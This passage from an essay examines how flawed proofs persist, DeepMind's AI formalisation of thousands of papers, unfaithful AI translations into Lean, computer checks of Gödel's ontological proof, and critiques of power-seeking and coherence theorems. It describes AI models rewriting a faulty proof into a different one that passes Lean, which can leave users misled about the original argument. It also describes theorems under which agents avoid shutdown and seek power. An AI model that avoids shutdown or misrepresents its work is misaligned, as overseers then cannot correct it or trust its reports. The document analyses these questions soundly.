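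A theorem can be true even if its proof depends on a false lemma, partly because the lemma is often stronger than the theorem requires. Voevodsky's weaker lemma was enough for his main results. Likewise, Walter's claim could fail for PSL₂(49) without any simple group being missing from the list.

Another reason is that a faulty proof of a true theorem tends to go unnoticed for longer than a false theorem. People who use a false theorem may stumble on a counterexample, but a true theorem has none, so someone has to read the proof closely enough to see the fault. Gwern gives the example of Isaac Newton, who solved a probability problem in two ways. One solution correctly enumerated the cases. The other was completely wrong but gave the same answer, and readers took more than 250 years to notice the error. Mathematicians like to formalise old theorems, and we should expect errors that have gone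 unnoticed for decades to be mostly faulty proofs of true theorems.

Mathematicians' intuition about what is true also helps, but it is less reliable for unfamiliar objects. Gwern quotes Henri Poincaré's example of continuous functions, whose graphs have no breaks. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that every such function has a derivative, or slope, because the curves they knew had one, but others later constructed continuous functions that have none.

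### How belief spreads through a network

Claims can also gain support from their consequences, but a calculation based on a single chain of steps leaves this support out. Viteri and DeDeo's model includes it, which helps explain why belief in long proofs stayed so high in the model.

In the model, a reader regards each claim in a proof as either true or false at any given moment, starting with a mild leaning towards "true". The reader repeatedly reconsiders each claim in light of the claims directly linked to it, both those it relies on and those that follow from it. The latter matter because a lemma with sensible consequences seems more likely to be right. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time they regard it as true.

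The strength of each link depends on the error rate per step, ε:

ε = 1 / (1 + e^(2β))

Here β measures how reliable the link is, and e^(2β) is the factor by which one neighbour changes the odds. At an error rate of 1%, the factor is 99. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and has three neighbours, and the reader accepts two of them and rejects the third. Each accepted neighbour multiplies the odds by 99 and the rejected one divides them by 99, so the claim ends up at 99 to 1 in favour.

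When the error rate drops below roughly 10%, belief in the theorem jumps towards certainty. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition, by analogy with sudden physical changes such as water freezing.

The jump happens because many paths connect the claims. Influence fades exponentially along any one path, but in a densely connected network, the number of paths between two claims can grow exponentially with path length. If it grows fast enough to offset the fading, belief in one claim can affect belief in another at any distance. Chains and branching trees can't produce the jump because they have only one path between any two claims.

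Formal proofs are dense enough because they reuse a few claims heavily, sometimes hundreds of times as often as the average claim. The network for the four colour theorem (four colours are enough for any map) contains 12,407 claims. A chain of that length with a 1% error rate per claim would almost certainly contain a mistake, but the model gives an average belief in the theorem of 98.9%.

Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem scores lower. Viteri and DeDeo coded it by hand as 142 claims, and belief in the theorem reached 94.1%, whereas a chain of 142 such steps would have a 24% chance of holding. They attribute the lower score partly to the way people write, since Wiles did not mention common lemmas every time he used them. The network therefore has fewer of the heavily used claims that connect distant parts of a proof.

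The networks also contain clusters of claims with many links to each other and few to the rest of the proof. A reader who doubts one cluster can therefore still become confident about another.

Giving more weight to consequences can raise belief, but past a certain point it lowers belief, because the reader then judges everything by the conclusion and mostly ignores the premises.

### The theorems that turned out to be false

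The model describes how people come to believe theorems, not why theorems are true. In a proof, a claim that cites five lemmas usually needs all five, so each link is a requirement rather than an alternative route. If one essential lemma is false, the proof is unsound however densely its claims are connected. Viteri and DeDeo point out that a theorem with a flawed proof may have many reasonable consequences, which could lead mathematicians to believe in it "incorrectly but explosively".

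This seems to have happened with Roos's 1961 theorem, which mathematicians used for four decades before Neeman found a counterexample. In the model, each apparently successful use would have made the theorem more credible. Roos later proved that it holds under one extra condition, which most familiar cases satisfy. People who applied the theorem to those cases got correct results and had no reason to doubt it.

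Mathematicians had evidence for crystalline cohomology that didn't depend on Roby's lemma being true. They had used the theory for calculations they could also do with other theories, and the answers agreed. The number of later papers that cite a result is much weaker evidence if those papers assume the result without testing it.

Sometimes a repair fails and nobody knows whether the theorem is true. Bernstein lists several such cases from leading journals. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted a theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* eight years earlier and said that its truth was unknown. Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted a 2005 theorem in 2009 and said that others should treat the question as open. Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann withdrew a 1994 result because they could not prove it as generally as they had stated it. All five had good reason to look for a repair, so it would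 be a mistake to assume that one always exists.

Viteri and DeDeo suggest that fatal errors might occur in networks whose different shape prevents the jump in belief. If so, an argument's structure would help show whether its conclusion is true. Testing this would require invalid proofs to compare with the valid ones. Bernstein's list could supply some, but somebody would have to map the claims in each.

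Until then, the fact that many claims about AI fit together is little reason to trust them more. Suppose a book argues that companies will race to build powerful systems and will therefore neglect safety. A reader who accepts the second claim may find the first more plausible, and vice versa. The reader can become more confident in both without any new evidence about how companies behave.

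## Google DeepMind's machine check of 25,000 papers

Formal checks of famous theorems reveal little about how often ordinary papers are wrong. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection that appeared in early December 2026, covers tens of thousands of ordinary papers in mathematics and computer science. Google's AI model Gemini 4 rewrote their definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean. It reported that a main result was false in about 4% of the papers, but nobody yet knows how many of those reports are right.

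### How Gemini checked the papers

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) dates the first files to 2 December and the project's shared library of definitions and theorems to 4 December. DeepMind set up 42 repositories (online folders of code) for papers from different periods, from before 1500 up to 2026, but has so far filled only the modern ones. Noles, in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, reports that 19 of the 42 contain only a licence and a description, and that 94% of the papers date from 2020 or later. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives 5,483 papers from 2026, 4,837 from 2025 and 4,617 from 2024, which together make up more than half of the collection.

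For each paper, Gemini wrote formal versions of the statements and then tried to prove them. Lean lets users skip a difficult step by typing "sorry" in its place, but none of the project's files contains a "sorry". When Gemini couldn't prove a formal statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample, and if it found one, Lean checked that too. Gemini listed the successful counterexamples under the heading "Refuted Key Results", and news reports call a paper with that heading "flagged".

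新智元 describes how this worked for a paper on Bayesian learning, a way of updating a model as data arrive. Several of its theorems assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits, always reaches a lowest value. Gemini produced a counterexample, a curve like e^(−x) that keeps falling towards zero as x grows but never reaches it, so it has no lowest value and the theorems fail. Gemini then added the missing condition and proved the corrected versions. The researchers had probably never thought about curves of this kind, and the repaired theorems may cover every case they cared about.

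Many papers also depend on large earlier theorems that nobody has written in Lean. DeepMind calls these "megatheorems" and adds them as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Radar Digital notes that the project lists them for each paper, so readers can see what each proof assumes. Such a proof holds only if the megatheorem is true and Gemini has stated it correctly. If Gemini misstated one in a way that contradicted the rest of mathematics, Lean would accept a proof of anything, including a refutation of a correct theorem.

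### 27,939 papers or 25,031

News reports give two totals for the number of papers. Radar Digital reports 27,939, citing a 5 December count by a group called Vibe Math Lab, and Noles gives the same total two days later. Of these papers, 1,109 (4.0%) are flagged. Root.cz's *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, an undated item on a Czech technology site, gives 25,031 papers, with main results refuted in about 4%. The item links to an article about the 1,109 flagged papers, so it came out after the larger count was circulating, and its smaller total doesn't seem to be an earlier count of a growing collection. DeepMind may have removed some entries, or the two counts may define an entry differently.

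Root.cz also reports that 75% of the papers received remarks about differences in wording and other smaller points. For example, in the quantum computing paper that 新智元 mentions, Gemini found four possible discrepancies in the statements and set-up, and proposed corrections that don't change the paper's algorithm or its conclusions about speed.

The check flagged 2.1% of the mathematics papers and 5.9% of the computer science papers, according to Noles. Since the overall rate is 4.0%, about half the papers must be in each field, and roughly three quarters of the flagged papers must be in computer science. Computer scientists may make more mistakes, but they also tend to invent a new model or set of rules for each paper, which gives an AI more chances to misread a definition that appears nowhere else.

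### Why a flag is not a confirmed error

A counterexample that Lean accepts refutes the statement that Gemini wrote, which may differ from the paper's own claim. Gemini may have mistranslated a definition, or missed a condition that the authors stated twenty pages earlier or left unstated because everyone in the field assumes it. According to Root.cz, Gemini also sometimes worked from an old version of a paper, and the authors may already have corrected the mistake. Some of the papers are preprints that no referee has read, so even a real error in one of them is not evidence that peer review failed.

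Even a low rate of misreading would produce many false flags, because most of the papers presumably have true main results. If Gemini wrongly refuted the main result of 1% of those papers, that would produce about 270 flags, a quarter of the total. At 3%, about three quarters of the flags would be false. Nobody has measured the rate. Specialists could estimate it by judging a random sample of a hundred flagged papers, which would take a modest group a few weeks.

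DeepMind is more cautious about *Formal Papers* than much of the coverage. In its notice on the collection, DeepMind calls it experimental and warns that a person still has to verify the remarks and check that each formal statement matches the original.

### A disputed ergodic theorem

One of the flagged papers, published in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* in 2025, is about ergodic theorems. These theorems concern systems that change by repeating a rule, such as a point that moves round a circle by the same angle at every step. They give conditions under which the average of a quantity measured at each step settles towards a particular value as the number of steps grows.

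According to Root.cz, which follows an account on a site called Tokenstrom, the paper's claim implies that certain averages approach 1. Gemini gave a case in which their real part stays at one half. The averages here are complex numbers, which have the form x + iy, where x is the real part. The distance from such a number to 1 is

√((x − 1)² + y²)

and with x fixed at one half, this is at least one half whatever y is. However many steps go into the average, it never gets closer to 1 than that. If the example is a fair one, the claim is false as it stands, and no better proof could rescue it.

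The example is fair only if it satisfies every condition in the paper, including the unwritten ones, and the paper claims convergence in the sense that Gemini gave it. Lean can't check either of these. Many ergodic theorems allow exceptions for a negligible set of starting points, and a counterexample at one of those points would not refute such a theorem. The paper was refereed, and the disputed claim also appears in the journal's version, so it was not corrected before publication.

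Gemini proposed a repair that uses a different method of approximation, but it also raised several other problems with the paper that it could not repair. Root.cz concludes that the paper's validity remains in doubt, and it mentions no reply from the authors or from other specialists. The authors may not have heard about the flag, because the project's records label papers "not-contacted", which 新智元 says means that nobody has approached the authors yet. A second label, "agent-reviewed", means that an AI agent did the reviewing. For now, a mathematician who wants to build on the theorem has good reason to work through the counterexample first.

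The objection to a second paper, on computational complexity, from the proceedings of the 2026 ICALP conference, would be harder to judge. The paper adds a rule to a system for constructing proofs and argues that the larger system is more powerful. In Root.cz's account, Gemini's objection is that the new rule already follows from the old ones. If so, adding it changes nothing, and three of the paper's claims are in doubt. The objection depends on how Gemini wrote down the old rules. If it made one of them slightly more permissive than intended, the new rule might follow only in Gemini's version.

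### What Lean certifies

Lean checks that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means the same thing as the sentence in the paper. 新智元 compares a mistranslated statement to an exam question that a pupil copies down wrongly and then solves perfectly.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example of a translation error. Someone asks an AI to translate into Lean the statement that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the AI writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements are true and have proofs, so Lean accepts a proof of the wrong one.

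In their subtler example, a textbook author defines n as the smallest natural number with a certain property, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. In one version, the property is that n is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such n exists, because every natural number n equals n + 0, so r does not exist either. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The formal version therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and Lean accepts the proof. Nothing in the output would alert a reader that the original sentence was about a number that does not exist.

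Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the number exists. This is even harder than the halting problem, deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing showed no program can do in general. So no AI translator can always tell whether to translate such a passage or refuse. They call building a translator that gives only faithful translations a major open problem. Their result is about the worst case, and human referees have no known way around it either. A translator can also often avoid the problem by writing "if such a number exists" into the formal statement. The theorem doesn't establish how often a good translator goes wrong on ordinary papers, which is what matters for the 1,109 flags.

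An episode from the spring of 2026 suggests that AI translations into Lean can very often be unfaithful. Meta announced that its AI agents had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 formal definitions and theorems. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. For one book, Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had tested for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems. Google DeepMind's review by AI agents is a similar safeguard, although Gemini 4 is a newer model and may well be better at it.

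### A correct formal proof of a wrong argument

A formal statement can be a perfect translation while the formal proof has little to do with the written one. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad proof. The theorem was that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is −1 or more, which is true. The bad proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and declared that neither factor could be negative. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and this product equals −1, so the factorisation is wrong. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

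This happens because the AI starts from a formal statement and a written proof, and keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the formal proof proves the statement, but doesn't compare it with the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can only succeed by finding a different one.

The same thing can happen in research. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that their solutions can "blow up", or become infinite in finite time. It published a paper with Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. In one lemma, the paper controls the first m derivatives of one function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds on a term involving pressure, by different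 methods.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof contains a mistake. They argue that the code is not evidence for the parts of the paper it does not follow. A mathematician who wanted to use the m + 4 bound in other work would have to check the paper's own proof of it. As with the papers Bergman reviewed, later authors could inherit an error from a lemma that everyone assumed someone had checked.

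This also limits the kinds of error that a project like Formal Papers can find. Gemini can refute a false theorem with a counterexample, but if a theorem is true and its published proof is faulty, Gemini may prove it another way. It might mention the fault in its remarks, but the Lean check doesn't require it to. Most of the papers with serious errors in Lamport's count had a faulty proof but no result that Bergman reported to be false. The 2.1% of mathematics papers with flags is therefore best compared with the 13% of Bergman's papers that had a false result. Even that comparison is loose, because Gemini's flags cover only main results and it will have missed some counterexamples.

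Formal statements also need checking when an AI has produced the mathematics itself. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another fourteen, which Leech et al. consider normal for frontier research.

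Bugs in Lean, like the one Trail of Bits exploited, are a smaller worry than mistranslations. Anyone can recheck old proofs with a corrected version of Lean, but doing so won't fix a mistranslation.

Some researchers are building tools to help with the comparison. 新智元 describes HumanLean, a system from Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich that uses AI to trace the theorems and assumptions behind a proof and point out where the formal code and the written text differ. Translating the Lean code back into English is of limited help because, as Bastounis and colleagues observe, somebody must then check that the new English text matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original argument.

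### Checking what a sentence means

If three quarters of these papers need some remark about wording or other small points, an argument about AI will need far more, because mathematicians define their terms and most writers on AI do not. For example, the critics claim that engineers find and correct faults in weaker AI systems before they build stronger ones. An opponent might try to refute this with one serious fault that a company noticed only after release. That would refute the claim that engineers catch every fault in time, but it would barely affect the claim that they catch most of the dangerous ones, which may be all the critics need. Before either side gathers evidence, they have to agree on which faults count, what share of them engineers must catch, and how soon. Company records might then settle much of the remaining disagreement.

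The claim that people will lose control of advanced AI needs the same treatment. Readers may take it to mean that nobody will be able to switch the systems off, or that no government will dare to because hospitals and banks depend on them. A demonstration that engineers can shut down any data centre within a minute would be strong evidence against the first claim but almost no evidence against the second.

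A critic can therefore disprove a claim that the author never made, as Gemini may have done with some of the 1,109 papers. Suppose a critic has a 97% chance of reading each of an argument's twenty claims as the author meant it. If the misreadings are independent, the critic has only a 54% chance of reading all twenty correctly. Supporters can also misread the argument and defend a stronger or weaker version than the author wrote.

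Authors also respond to objections differently in the two fields. When a theorem turns out to need an extra condition, mathematicians add it to the statement, so everyone can see that the theorem now covers fewer cases. Someone making an informal argument about AI risk can respond to a good objection by leaving the sentence unchanged and saying that it always had a weaker meaning. Readers who accept that explanation should recheck the later steps, since some steps may have relied on the stronger meaning.

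## Gödel's ontological proof and the power-seeking theorems: verbal arguments turned into mathematics

A philosopher who writes an argument in formal logic has to state every premise, and can't later weaken one without changing the symbols. A computer can then check whether the conclusion follows. Computer scientists have spent more than a decade doing this with the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Their results show what formal checking can settle in philosophy, which helps in judging the theorems people cite in support of AI risk.

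### Gödel's premises

In spring 1970 Gödel asked Dana Scott, a logician at Princeton, to look after some papers in case he fell ill and died. One contained a sketch of a proof that God exists. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) recall that Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar without Gödel's permission, and that word of it spread quickly. Gödel's own manuscript, also dated 1970, turned up among his papers after his death.

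The argument leaves one notion undefined, that of a "positive" property, which is roughly one that a perfect being should have. A being is Godlike if it has every positive property. An article in the journal *Zygon*, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists the five premises of Scott's version:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily entails is also positive.
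3. Being Godlike is a positive property.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is a positive property.

Scott's version also defines a property as an essence of a thing if the thing has it and it necessarily entails every other property the thing has. It defines a thing as existing necessarily if, however the world had turned out, each of its essences would have belonged to something.

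The proof first shows that every positive property is possible. An impossible property, such as being a round square, trivially entails every other property, including its own negation. If an impossible property were positive, its negation would also be positive by premise 2, but premise 1 rules out both being positive. Being Godlike is positive, so a Godlike being is at least possible.

A Godlike being has only positive properties, because if it had any other property, the negation of that property would be positive and the being would have both. By premise 4, any Godlike being must have these same properties however the world turns out, so being Godlike is its essence. By premise 5, it exists necessarily. So if a Godlike being is possible, it is possible that one exists necessarily. In the usual logic of possibility and necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is true, so a Godlike being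 exists, and exists necessarily.

### The contradiction in Gödel's own version

Gödel's manuscript left out the condition that a thing must have the property that is defined as its essence. In 2013 Leo-II, a program that searches for proofs, derived a contradiction from his premises, as Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*.

Without the missing condition, being a round square is an essence of everything, because it entails every property. A thing could then exist necessarily only if there were a round square, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts the rest of the proof, in which premise 5 makes necessary existence a positive property and the first part shows that every positive property is possible.

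Philosophers had discussed the argument for about forty years without noticing the contradiction. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo needed a long time to understand Leo-II's output and turn it into an argument that people could follow. The contradiction arises even in the weakest standard logic of necessity, so choosing a different logic of that kind would not have removed it from Gödel's version.

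Contradictory premises entail every statement, including that God exists and that God does not. Gödel's conclusion therefore followed from his premises, but this was no reason to believe it. Scott had restored the missing condition because it seemed natural. According to *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019), he made the change while transcribing the argument, decades before anyone knew it was needed.

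For Scott's version, a second program found a simple model in which all the premises are true, so they are consistent. The provers also confirmed each step of the proof and showed that it works in a weaker modal logic than S5, the strong logic that some critics had objected to. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) has since translated the later study with Scott into Lean. A comparison program found that all 548 formal statements matched the originals, and Lean accepted a new proof of every named result.

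The formal work also shows that a conclusion can depend on a footnote. In place of premise 3, Gödel's manuscript has the premise that if two properties are positive, so is their combination, and a note extends this to any number of properties. *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller 2026) proves that without the note, the possibility of a Godlike being does not follow. Its counterexample is a world whose only beings are the natural numbers, where "greater than n" is positive for every n. For any two of these properties, some number has both, but no number has them all, so none is Godlike. Automated provers had failed to derive the possibility of a Godlike being without the note, and some readers attributed this to a weakness in the software.

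### Everything true becomes necessary

Scott's version is consistent, but it implies that everything true is necessarily true, which few people want to accept. Suppose it rained in Paris on Tuesday. A Godlike being then has the property of existing in a world where it rained in Paris on Tuesday. Being Godlike entails all of that being's properties, including this one, and a Godlike being exists necessarily, so it had to rain in Paris on Tuesday. The same reasoning applies to every other truth. Philosophers call this result modal collapse, and Sobel pointed it out long before researchers confirmed it with theorem provers.

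Someone who is sure that Tuesday could have been dry therefore has a reason to reject at least one of the five premises. The philosophers C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting have each changed the argument to reach the same conclusion without the collapse, and computer checks confirm that both versions do so.

In 2026 Odifreddi and Gomes argued that no such argument could really escape collapse. Gödel's positive properties form an ultrafilter, a collection that contains, for every property, either it or its negation but not both, along with whatever its members entail. They held that any argument that gives the positive properties this structure and makes God the being that generates the ultrafilter must lead to collapse.

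Benzmüller's counterexample in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* has two possible worlds and one being, which exists in both. A property is positive in a world if the being has it there. The being is therefore Godlike in both worlds, and the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each. It rains in only one of the worlds, so the rain is not necessary. Premise 4 fails in this model because "existing while it rains" is positive only in that world. Benzmüller proves that premise 4 and the collapse are equivalent whenever the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world.

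Odifreddi and Gomes could reply that they meant a single ultrafilter that is the same in every world. Benzmüller accepts that they would be right on this reading, for the kind of property Gödel had in mind. The remaining disagreement is about what "ultrafilter" should mean in this setting, which no theorem prover can resolve.

### What the check left open

The computer work showed that Scott's conclusion follows from his premises and that the premises can all be true together, but not that they are true. Properties may not divide neatly into positive ones and the rest, and necessary existence may not be a positive property.

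Benzmüller's collection includes a version of the argument that reverses the premises about positive properties and derives the necessary existence of an evil being, one that has every property that is not positive. Lean verifies both proofs. A reader who believes in the Godlike being but not the evil one therefore needs a reason from outside the formal work to prefer one set of premises.

One old criticism is that anyone who grants that a Godlike being is possible has already granted that one exists. Benzmüller says the formalism does not settle whether the possibility premise can be justified independently. Formalisation has still made the debate more precise, because a critic of Scott's version now has to say which premise is false instead of suspecting a gap in the reasoning.

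### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Part of the argument for AI risk has also been formalized. The argument claims that capable systems will seek power because power helps with almost any aim. Some critics have seen this claim as a projection of human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to test it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible plan. A reward function is the list that assigns a reward to each state. They define the power of a state s as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

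POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the total reward from the best plan that starts at s, and R(s) is the reward for being at s, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a machine can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places and stay at either one. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

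The theorem about behaviour comes from counting. Let the rewards for shutdown, A and B be 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and let the machine maximise only its long-run average reward.

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, go to B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, go to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, go to B |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, go to A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

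Staying on is best in four of the six orders because of a symmetry. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A pairs each order that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on to reach A. The two orders in which B has the highest reward also favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another. Under certain conditions on the layout of the states, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the action with more futures as favour the other. In many models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so most permutations favour avoiding it. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) strengthen the result for a small example with four places where the agent can stay for good, including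 shutdown. At least three-quarters of the permutations in that example make it best to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, which has far more states, they suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The power-seeking theorems are a good answer to the objection that arguments about AI risk project human instincts onto machines. The agent in the theorems has no fear of death and no wish to dominate anyone, yet it still avoids being switched off for most reward functions.

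Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorem is poor evidence for the claims it is supposed to support, including Joe Carlsmith's premise that some misaligned systems will seek power over people. Thorstad does not dispute the proof.

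To support a forecast of catastrophe, a theorem would have to show that many kinds of agent will seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Showing that they avoid shutdown falls far short of this. "Power" also has a weaker meaning here than usual. It is only an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, so an agent whose goal is to be switched off seeks power by switching itself off.

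Thorstad's most effective objection is to the counting. A share of permutations is a probability only if every permutation is equally likely. If someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her, helping has the highest value in only a quarter of the permutations of the four acts' values. Nobody would conclude that a decent person has a 75% chance of harming her. Companies do not choose what to reward at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

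Another example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then engineers could neutralise a dangerous system by offering it Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much like being switched off. In that case, the agent's choice depends on how it values its options, and the number of states tells us little.

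An older theorem has a similar weakness. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions and proved that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it of resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, comparing it to a coffee drinker's indifference to the welfare of the beans. Even an agent that cares somewhat about the region where people live may strip it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. But the model takes the agent's concern for each region as given. If designers make the agent care most about the region where people live, the same mathematics implies that it will move resources there from everywhere else.

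Thorstad also argues that the agents in these models, though supposedly clever enough to outwit humanity, are too simple to represent a moral reason against doing so.

### How far the objections go

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. This engineering claim may well be true, but their theorem provides no evidence for it. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that changing a system's rewards during training would change the goals it ends up with, so that most settings would produce systems that seek power. Thorstad responds that this goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument.

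Defenders have a better reply to the old lady example, which is that a decent person helps her because they already have decent motives. The two sides disagree about whether training will give AI systems such motives. Thorstad can't assume that it will, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, so both sides need other evidence on this point.

The Dreamland example also does less damage to the conclusion than to the theorem. An agent that wants to build a bridge has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, because the bridge won't get built in either case. This is the old informal argument that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. It assumes the agent has a goal in the outside world, and it doesn't require counting states.

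### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

The power-seeking theorem applies to agents that always choose the best plan for some reward function. A separate argument is meant to show that advanced AI systems would be something like that. It concerns expected utility, which an agent calculates for each option by giving every possible outcome a number, weighting that number by the outcome's probability, and adding up the results. An expected-utility maximiser always chooses the option with the highest total.

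According to the argument, any agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can offer it three swaps that leave it with its original fruit and three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Many writers on AI risk have said that "coherence theorems" prove something similar for every such agent. Advanced systems would presumably not throw away what they value, so they would be maximisers, and therefore likely to seek power and resist shutdown.

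Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem has this content. Thornley went through the ones that people usually cite:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | No mention of exploitation |
| Savage | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | No mention of exploitation |
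| Dutch book arguments | Someone can lock an agent into a sure loss if its beliefs break the rules of probability | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | No mention of exploitation or preferences |
| Complete class | A policy that no other policy beats across the board maximises expected utility | Assumes that the agent can rank its options consistently |

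The problematic axiom is completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps is not an expected-utility maximiser.

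A trader might seem able to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar and trades them for the album, since it doesn't prefer either side of the trade. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent, again with no preference, accepts and ends up with its original egg but without the dollar.

Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as they don't run in circles and the agent knows in advance which trades are coming. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but his arguments for the other three assume completeness.

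One commenter replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every possible switch between situations, and nobody can make it pay for a series of switches that returns it to where it started. If it would pay to move from a first situation to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. This is a true theorem about avoiding exploitation, so in a loose sense coherence theorems exist. Thornley answered that it rules out circular preferences but does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter noted that the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch.

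The commenter then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but thought that sense peculiar. On this view, the earlier writers may not have made a real mistake, because people who describe a theorem in ordinary English always leave out some conditions. This defence is weaker for a condition as important as completeness, on which the whole inference from "not exploitable" to "maximiser" depends. Another commenter wanted a more compelling case against completeness itself. That is fair, because Thornley shows that a capable agent could have preferential gaps, but not that trained AI systems will.

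The two sides disagreed less on the practical question than the title of Thornley's post suggests. The first commenter held that anyone who argues for AI risk from coherence theorems must also show that AI systems will have goals, which the commenter thought plausible for other reasons. Thornley agreed that this needs a separate argument.

### Three ways a theorem can fail an argument

A theorem can fail to support an argument because it is false, because it is true but proves less than people claim, or because it is true of a model that differs from the world in a way that matters.

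Odifreddi and Gomes's claim about modal collapse is false if the ultrafilter may differ from one world to another, and Benzmüller's two-world model is the counterexample. The claim that every agent other than an expected-utility maximiser is exploitable is also false, because an agent with preferential gaps can avoid exploitation by following Thornley's rule. Nobody had proved that claim, though writers had assumed that well-known theorems did. Gödel's 1970 proof has a different defect. Its conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises contradict each other.

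The theorems in Thornley's table are all true, but they prove less than people claimed. People who cite the power-seeking theorem as proof that AI systems will take over also claim more than it proves, although Turner and colleagues were fairly careful to separate theorem from conjecture.

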